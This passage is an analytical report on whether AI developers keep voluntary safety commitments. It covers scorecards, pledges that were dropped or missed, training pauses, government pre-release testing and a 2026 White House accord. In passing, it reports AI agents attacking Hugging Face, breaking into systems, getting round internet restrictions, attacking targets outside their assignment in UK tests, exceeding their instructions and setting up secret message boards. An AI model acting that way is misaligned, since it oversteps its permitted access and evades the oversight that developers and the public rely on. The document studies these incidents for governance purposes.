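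If a federal reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as their own, California and New York can let developers follow it instead. A company that did so in California might then send its incident reports only to the federal government, but New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time.

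## Checking whether a voluntary commitment was kept

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but no authority checks the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 or at the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers and campaigners check them instead, mostly by reading what the companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was about 50%.

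### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Adobe, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All made essentially the same eight promises, which Wang and colleagues divided into 30 tests.

| | What the companies promised the White House | Tests | Average score |
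|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| 2 | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights against theft and leaks | 3 | 17% |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| 5 | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
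| 6 | Publish what models can and can't do, and what they are suitable for | 7 | 64% |
| 7 | Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| 8 | Help to tackle society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made eight further commitments, and this time the signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). They promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to assign responsibility for this work within the company, report publicly on their progress, and explain how outsiders were involved. The text then repeats most of the White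 House list as current best practice. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes that the companies also agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

To check whether a company kept a voluntary commitment, someone has to find the commitment's exact wording and date, split it into separate tests, decide what counts as evidence, score each test, let the company respond, and record later changes.

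### From a promise to a set of tests

Small differences in wording can decide whether a promise applies. In July 2023 the White House commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". By September they covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Adobe was unlikely to build anything beyond the industry frontier, so under the July wording it would have promised almost nothing.

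The commitments also last only until regulations covering the same issues come into force. A company could argue that its promise to publish safety information lapsed when Senate Bill 53 took effect, so a checker should decide how to treat that argument before scoring anything from 2026.

The list of signatories can change too. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. It would be unreasonable to judge them as if, like the original signatories, they had nine months to write a framework.

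Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 tests word for word from the White House text, so no company could object that they had invented a promise. Each test has a yes-or-no answer, but the researchers had to write their own rules for what counts as a yes. For example, companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", which deal with abuse of their products. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

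### Evidence and scoring

A checker should set the rules on evidence before searching, or they may accept a blog post from one company and reject a similar one from another. Wang and colleagues accepted only documents that the companies had deliberately released by 31 December 2024. They read hundreds of them, using an AI search tool to find ones they had missed by hand. They ignored leaks and press reports because they thought companies should control their own scores by choosing what to publish. This treats the companies equally, but it also means a well-documented breach can't lower a score. A checker in 2026 might reasonably admit court filings, such as California's complaint against OpenAI.

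Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test, and all four discussed the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. The agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. If each scorer awarded about as many points as the final results contain, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

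The scorers also recorded a reason for each score, which lets readers find possible mistakes. Amazon lost a point on the range of its red-teaming because the scorers found no evidence that it tested whether models could copy themselves. Anthropic got the same point, though the reason recorded for it doesn't mention self-copying. Anthropic's documents may well cover the subject, but a reader would have to check them to find out.

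### The company's reply and later changes

The checker should show each company its draft scores before publication, because the company may know of a document that the checker missed. Wang and colleagues don't describe this step, although two of them had worked on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which let companies contest their scores. They cite Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the seven original signatories in 2024 how they had kept their promises. All but Inflection replied. The checker should print the company's reply but change a score only if the company produces evidence that meets the rules, because otherwise the companies that argue hardest will get the best scores.

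Asking companies directly can also produce facts they would not advertise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and five of them answered a survey sent out for it in April. According to the index's grading sheet, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents, although SB 53 already obliged it to report some.

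After publication, the checker should keep dated copies of every document, because companies remove or bury old pages. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but commits them to explaining the change publicly, so an unexplained rewrite breaks that commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. If a company rewrites a promise in March, the checker should still judge its February conduct against the old wording.

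### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In the third White House commitment, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. Wang and colleagues found three testable promises in it, and these are their scores for three of the companies:

| Test | Adobe | Amazon | Anthropic |
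|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | 0: no evidence | 1: describes how it secures weights on its cloud service | 1: describes controls that need two people, among other measures |
| Has "a robust insider threat detection program" | 0: no evidence | 0: nothing specific to its Nova models | 1: its safety framework mentions an insider-risk programme |
| Limits access to people "whose job function requires it" | 0: no evidence | 0: no evidence | 0: mentions access controls but not this restriction |
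| Score | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Amazon scored zero for insider threats because the scorers' rule on evidence required a programme that covered its main AI models. A checker who accepted a company-wide programme might have awarded the point.

Google also got one point, and Microsoft and OpenAI got two each. The other 11 companies got none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%, the lowest average for any of the eight commitments.

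The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, seemingly because one table gives Palantir all three points, while the text lists it among the companies with none. With those points, the total is 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and only ten companies have zero. The overall average also varies slightly. It is 53% in the first version's abstract, 52% in the abstract on the journal's website, where Wang and colleagues published the study in October 2025, and 54% in the abstract of their proceedings paper, whose main text gives 53.3%. None of this changes the conclusions, but anyone quoting the study should say which figure they are using.

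### What a zero means

Anthropic scored zero for limiting access because the scorers found no public statement that only people who needed access to the weights had it. That does not mean all its employees could copy the weights, since a company might protect them very well without saying so, perhaps to avoid helping a thief.

Wang and colleagues accept this but still count the zero. They argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly to win public trust and have often spoken in favour of transparency. They also note that at least one company passed each test on weights. If Anthropic can mention its insider-risk programme without obvious harm, other companies can probably mention theirs.

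The argument is convincing for basic facts, such as whether a programme exists, and weaker for details of how it works. The paper acknowledges that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised publication. Seven of the 30 tests cover that commitment. For many of the others, a company could have done exactly what it promised and still scored zero. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether companies have demonstrated compliance than of whether they complied, though a promise is of little use to a public that can't check whether it was kept.

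A point can also mislead. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images, and they passed most of the tests on marking such content because they had nothing to mark, so the 92% average for that commitment overstates compliance. A checker could avoid both problems with separate codes for "contradicted by other evidence" and "not applicable".

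### Earlier and later signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed last, only about five months before the cut-off, and scored 13%. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap between the first two groups, since both had more than 15 months. They suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap is weak evidence about whether signing changed anything.

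The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, were all among the seven early signatories, and they took the top six places. The seventh signatory, Inflection, scored 37%. The study therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum or being a large AI developer. Membership also earned some points directly, because the scorers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information about risks.

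### How wording defeats checking

The two promises below are about equally easy to understand, but only the first is easy to check.

| | Precise: Seoul, 2024 | Vague: White House, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit | "Commit generally to ... protecting children" |
| Required action | Publish a document | Not stated |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None |
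| Where to look | The company's website | Anywhere in the company's business |
| What would break it | No framework by the deadline | Unclear |

Anyone can count in an afternoon how many of the 16 original Seoul signatories appear on METR's lists of safety frameworks. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of them. METR's later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same ten, plus two companies that were not among the original 16.

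Judging whether the published documents fulfil the commitment is less precise than counting them. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. This count and METR's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Six companies had published nothing, and it seems that another four, including Meta and xAI, had published something the group considered inadequate. The Seoul text called for thresholds without defining how specific they had to be, and the group thought every company's thresholds were vague, including those of the companies it passed.

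Some verbs make a promise almost impossible to break. Companies told the White House they would "work toward information sharing", and one meeting might count as working toward it. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information under a new agreement, but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, it didn't say which firms had shared what. Google DeepMind's safety framework similarly says that if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Google decides whether the risk is serious enough and which information is relevant, and it promises only to try to share that information.

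A commitment can be checkable even if it keeps some information secret. A company could promise to give Britain's AI Security Institute its test results at least 14 days before each release, and to publish the date when it did so. The public would not see the results, but the institute could contradict a false date. Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part. For the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its actions alongside its promises, which gives a checker a starting point.

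### Why scorecards disagree

Scorecards for AI companies go back at least to 2023, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored policies that companies had published at the British government's request. Google DeepMind got 75% and Meta 48%. Some later scorecards don't measure whether companies kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, compares companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so a company could do badly even if it had kept every promise.

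| Scorecard | What it measures | Who grades | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether companies published the frameworks promised in Seoul, and how good they are | The watchdog group itself | 16 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence for the White House promises | Two of the authors, then all four where they disagreed | 16 |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025 | Frameworks, against 65 weighted criteria | The paper's authors | 12 |
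| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety conduct in general, with 37 indicators in six areas | Seven outside experts | 9 |

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of these, and the Seoul commitments are only one of its 37 indicators. Others cover military work, benchmark results and whistleblowing. Experts read the evidence the institute has collected and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know about. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages their grades without revealing who gave which grade. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

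OpenAI's C from the Future of Life Institute is compatible with its 83% from Wang and colleagues. They gave a point for the minimum that could reasonably count as keeping a promise, while the institute's experts grade against what they think a company ought to do. In the December edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the reviewers also complained of a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices, which a scorecard based only on the frameworks can't detect.

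Anthropic ranks above OpenAI in the index, but it scored 24 points to OpenAI's 25 in the White House study. That study had an average of seven initial disagreements per company, so a one-point lead means very little. The rankings also depend on the weighting. Google finished ahead of Microsoft when each of the 30 tests counted equally. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, Microsoft leads Google by 74% to 72%, and the average for all 16 companies falls to 49%.

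Two rankings from July 2025 disagreed more noticeably. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Google DeepMind and xAI above Meta. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down because the company's policies contained few firm commitments, although it did some good safety research. The institute gives credit for such research, so Google DeepMind could score better in its index without having promised anything more.

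The 2026 index also ranked Z.ai fifth and xAI seventh, even though xAI had published a safety framework, as both companies had promised in Seoul, and the institute found that Z.ai still had none. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a reader who used it to judge which of the two had kept its promise to publish a framework.

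Part of the index also measures how companies respond to the institute itself. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether its leaders endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse the statement and still keep every commitment it had made. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, and the published grades don't show how much of the fall was due to the missing survey rather than its conduct. The institute publishes the evidence behind each indicator, so a reader interested only in the Seoul promises can read that entry and ignore the overall grade.

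## Whether voluntary commitments change behaviour

In 2010, sixteen food companies pledged to cut the calories they sold in the United States by 1.5 trillion a year by 2015. Their calorie sales had already been falling before the pledge, according to a 2014 evaluation by Shu Wen Ng and Barry Popkin of the University of North Carolina. The companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, more than four times the cut they had pledged, but that comparison starts three years before the pledge.

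A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. The scores for the White House commitments also can't show whether signing changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recorded what 16 signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024, but had no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that never signed.

Showing that a promise changed behaviour requires comparing signatories with similar non-signatories, both before and after the promise. Suppose the share of models that outsiders test before release rises from 40% to 70% among signatories, and from 40% to 65% among the others. Something else probably accounts for 25 points of the signatories' 30-point rise, which leaves about five for the promise. That estimate would be too high if companies that already planned to test more were more likely to sign, and too low if non-signatories copied the signatories.

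It is hard to compare frontier AI developers that sign voluntary commitments with those that don't, because there are few developers and nearly all of them sign. The EU's code of practice offers one possible comparison, since Meta was the only major developer to refuse it altogether. But one company is a weak control group, and the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code. The blogger thezvi, in *The Week in AI Governance*, expected the code to make even Anthropic do more.

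### Evidence from other industries

The chemical industry provides better evidence. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Members had to sign up to the code, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they followed it, and the association didn't expel companies that ignored it.

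Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), followed about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that plants had to report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and industry. Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse pollution were also more likely to join, perhaps because they needed the good publicity more.

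Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the programme using data up to 2001 and a method meant to account for members not being a random sample. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper on industrial accidents, they found that members had about three fewer accidents a year per hundred plants, a reduction of roughly 69%.

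The two results may differ because explosions and pollution harm different people. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its staff, so managers already have reason to follow advice on preventing one. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, which gives managers less reason to reduce it. If that explanation is right, Responsible Care spread useful advice but did not make companies bear costs for other people's benefit.

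The pattern extends beyond the chemical industry. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008). Non-participants improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than participants did. The gap was widest in programmes that let companies monitor themselves.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied records of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded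 that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

Companies can also change their behaviour because they fear future rules. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied toxic emissions in American states between 1988 and 1992. Emissions fell faster where environmental groups had more members, which they took as a sign that companies there expected stricter laws. If a company in such a state signed a pledge and cut its pollution, the pledge might not have caused the cut.

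AI developers may care more about their reputation than chemical manufacturers do, because they are few and depend on scarce researchers. The bigger difference is that outsiders can measure less of what AI developers do. Most of these studies were possible because the law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had made a voluntary commitment. There are no comparable public figures on how often each developer's agents escape from tests.

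### When keeping a promise pays

Short and Toffel's finding about surveillance makes sense if a company weighs what a promise costs against what it might lose by breaking it. Suppose it keeps a promise only when

C < B + pL

where C is the cost of keeping the promise, B is the direct benefit of keeping it, p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and L is what the company loses if they do. L could include customers, staff or a fine.

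For illustration, take a promise to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. All the numbers here are invented. The delay costs 100 in lost sales and saves 20 by preventing faults that the company would have had to fix. There is an even chance that anybody notices a breach, and exposure would cost the company 100:

B + pL = 20 + (0.5 × 100) = 70

Breaking the promise has an expected cost of 70, which is less than the 100 that the delay would cost, so the company breaks it. The company would keep the promise if the chance of detection rose above 0.8, if exposure cost more than 160, or if the delay cost less than 70. An outside auditor raises the chance of detection. Senator Josh Hawley's proposed liability law would raise the cost of exposure. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his prediction that developers facing it would "pay a little bit more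 attention" to how they train their agents.

A rival can raise C without doing anything improper. If no competitor is close to releasing a similar model, a month's delay may lose the company few customers and cost it only 60, so it keeps its promise. If a rival is about to release one, the same delay might cost 100. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes the same problem between countries, where neither is willing to hold back while the other continues.

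Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer reserves that right, one company's lapse can lead the others to weaken their commitments. An agreement to delay together would reduce C for all of them, which is one reason Dario Amodei wants the industry to coordinate its pace. Competition law may prevent such an agreement, and Hawley opposes an exemption because he doesn't want the companies "colluding any further".

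Companies can also rewrite the promise, an option the inequality leaves out. In the example, keeping the promise has a net cost of 80 and breaking it has an expected cost of 50. If criticism for announcing a weaker policy would cost only 30, a company that cares only about these costs will announce one. Real executives have other motives, including a sincere fear of what their models might do.

### Promises dropped and missed

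In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead.

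The change has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped and its competitors had not, less careful companies might have released equally dangerous models. Anthropic also announced the new policy openly and replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, which it may be more likely to deliver.

But the competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it judged that pausing would hurt it too much. Outsiders can't tell whether the old policy would soon have required a pause. If it would have, the rewrite changed what the company did next. If not, the company gave up a promise it could have kept for now without pausing, which would suggest that it expected to need the freedom later.

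Other companies have failed to keep promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to its superalignment team over four years. In May 2024, after the team had broken up, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety document until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had honoured them.

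In both cases the company suffered some bad publicity and carried on. The breach was easy to detect, but L in the inequality was small.

### Pauses and withheld models

In 2026 developers also took several expensive steps that they said were for safety. The table draws on the companies' own statements, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on news reports.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company did | What had happened before |
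|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public | The model had found security flaws in every major operating system |
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks; it held its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber-security tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | In July it had disclosed three break-ins by its models |
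| By 25 September | OpenAI paused most remaining work in which its most capable models used tools | An agent had got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic said it would delay training a new model by at least six weeks | Amodei was calling for legal limits on AI development |

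These acts are evidence that frontier developers will sometimes give up time and money, but they do not show that the developers did so because of their promises.

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly about six weeks after it removed its pledge to pause. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that the company gave unprecedented cyber-security risks as its reason. The Seoul commitments may have had some influence, since Anthropic had promised in them not to release a model whose risks it could not keep within its limits, but the danger itself seems a simpler explanation. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system and could combine several flaws into an attack without expert help, so a public release might have led to attacks that people would trace to Anthropic.

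Anthropic also gave up less by withholding Mythos from the public than it would have by abandoning the model. It gave access to selected partners such as banks and large technology companies, and in June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei estimated that Chinese models would catch up in six to twelve months. The restraint could therefore give defenders time to repair their systems, but only until competitors caught up.

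OpenAI's August pause is more closely tied to a promise. Its framework calls for safeguards even during development once a model reaches the highest level of danger, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyber-security. But California law already required OpenAI to follow its framework, so the promise was no longer purely voluntary. The company had also just learned that hundreds of its agents had attacked another business. A spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* said the company had strengthened its safeguards "since the incident".

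A rough comparison between companies also suggests that the break-ins, more than the promises, led to the pauses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all made the same promises in Seoul, but only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that had disclosed break-ins in July, announced training pauses in August. Five companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, and others may have paused without saying so.

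The reasons for the September pause are harder to separate. Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked the pause to the agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September. Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts an incident came first, but legal pressure was also growing, with state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission investigating the company.

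News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra broke the day before executives met President Trump and two days before Hawley's Senate hearing. The timing suggests that political pressure may have played a part, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the company had seen in July what damage such behaviour could do. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said on television the day after the news broke that the company was "pacing" its progress and needed convincing safety arguments "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". He may have meant the public, customers or politicians, and probably all of them mattered. OpenAI's internal messages might show which reason came up first, if California's attorney general obtains them.

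Anthropic announced no training pause while its pledge to pause was in force, and two in the nine months after dropping it. This counts against the idea that the pledge was decisive, but it doesn't show that the pledge was useless, because the company's models were much less capable in 2023 and might never have met its conditions for a pause. A developer can evidently pause without having promised to, when its own models have alarmed it or when it expects politicians to act.

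### Sharing models with government testers

Developers have also let government experts test models before release, which is among the better signs that companies can keep a promise even after a poor start. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on such tests. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only main laboratory that had given Britain's institute any access before release. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

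British testing of GPT-6 Astra shows how useful this access can be. The institute received a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber-security filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. By the time those figures appeared, OpenAI had begun releasing Astra with filters and limits on its most powerful cyber functions.

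The institute could not have stopped the release. Its head, Henry de Zoete, told the Commons committee on 13 October that it could not prevent a company from publishing a model, even one it considered dangerous. Infobae reports that he said the institute doesn't certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, said when asked that the whole British regime was voluntary for the moment. On the same day, the head of the security service MI5 warned that AI could transform biological weapons. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, found the two statements hard to reconcile.

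If the institute publishes harsh findings, the company could give it less time with the next model, and the institute would have no legal recourse. This gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism, though there is little public evidence that any company has retaliated in this way.

The United States set up its own voluntary review by executive order in June 2026. A draft had given the government 90 days with a model before release, but the final order allowed 30 after objections from the industry and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, according to PPC Land (2026). The order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause that Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes as the most important in the document. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

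A shorter review is less of a burden on the companies, so they are more likely to take part, but it gives testers a third of the time to find faults. An agency that depends on volunteers will often have to choose between participation and thoroughness. The companies also benefit from the tests, because government specialists, some with access to secret intelligence, look for dangerous faults at no charge. B in the earlier inequality is therefore large, which may explain why this promise has lasted better than the promise to pause.

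### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

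- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that any problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees repairs

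The accord has no penalties and is neither a law nor an executive order. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Krishnan reports that at Hawley's hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

Blumenthal is right about the accord's legal force, and Anthropic had shown in February how easily a company can withdraw a safety promise. But that doesn't mean the companies will abandon the accord. Six competitors signed it in front of the president, so the first to abandon it would attract more attention than a company quietly editing its own policy. Displeasing the president could also be expensive for companies that want federal contracts or export permits. But he had said that morning that he would "never stifle" the technology, so it is doubtful that he would punish a company for moving too fast.

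The accord's wording is also weak. Its signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies over foreign investment writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that such a statement is false. The accord's last sentence is firmer, describing the companies as "committed to doing this". But the signed page gave no deadline and no standard for judging whether a control was "robust". Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist whose criticism appears in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that it didn't define "alignment" either.

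The accord also omitted the most demanding proposal then under discussion, that developers should slow down until safeguards caught up. Amodei had argued for this in an essay published on 12 September, and Altman and Musk had expressed agreement. The accord did include outside evaluation.

#### What followed

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the force's chair, said after its first meeting that it had agreed "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

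Dates arrived on 3 December, when officials met all six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises the White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
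| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises are much easier to check than the original page. On New Year's Day, a journalist could ask each company to name its auditor. The last promise is the weakest, because a company only has to aim to hold a meeting and can keep the promise without holding one. Since the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, a company could meet every deadline without the public learning what the auditor found.

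Even if every signatory appointed an auditor, that wouldn't show that the accord had worked. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators before they went to the White House. An appointment would be more informative if it came from a signatory that had made no such commitment and had not planned to hire an auditor. Microsoft is a possible comparison because it had representatives at the gathering, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), but is not among the six signatories. If Microsoft appointed a similar auditor in the same months, pressure on the whole industry would be a better explanation than the accord. The comparison would still rest on a single company, which had made earlier promises of its own.

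### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reasonably argue that laws are slower. Executives signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, while New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. OpenAI paused work within days of the escape on 20 September. To order such a pause, a regulator would have needed legal authority, staff who understood the system and probably time to defend the order in court.

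Voluntary commitments are also easier to correct than laws. When researchers discover that agents can set up a secret message board, a company can change its tests the same week, whereas a legislature that has defined a "critical safety incident" too narrowly may not return to the subject for years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that companies needed room to innovate on safety as well as on capabilities. That is a fair point about technical methods, which change quickly, but a less persuasive reason for letting companies decide whether to do any safety work at all. Anthropic used the same flexibility to remove its pledge.

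The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can later become law. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, 16 companies promised in Seoul to write their own, and California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators had working examples to copy, and companies could hardly claim that writing a framework was impossible. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps". If a legislature does, the law will apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, so comparing the two groups would miss the early promise's influence on behaviour.

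Commitments that become legal duties can also become voluntary again. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the White House (2024) said "built on" the commitments he had collected that summer, required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). OpenAI and Anthropic still continued to work with government testers in 2025. This is modest evidence for the defenders of voluntary commitments, though it concerned the kind of promise that burdens a developer least.

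A voluntary scheme may also delay the law it is supposed to prepare. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to "sidestep new government rules", and Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress propose compulsory safeguards. If legislators wait to see whether the accord works, they will need evidence that it has changed what the companies do. The four deadlines agreed in December won't produce that evidence, because nobody recorded what each company was already planning to do.

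## Ways to make a promise enforceable

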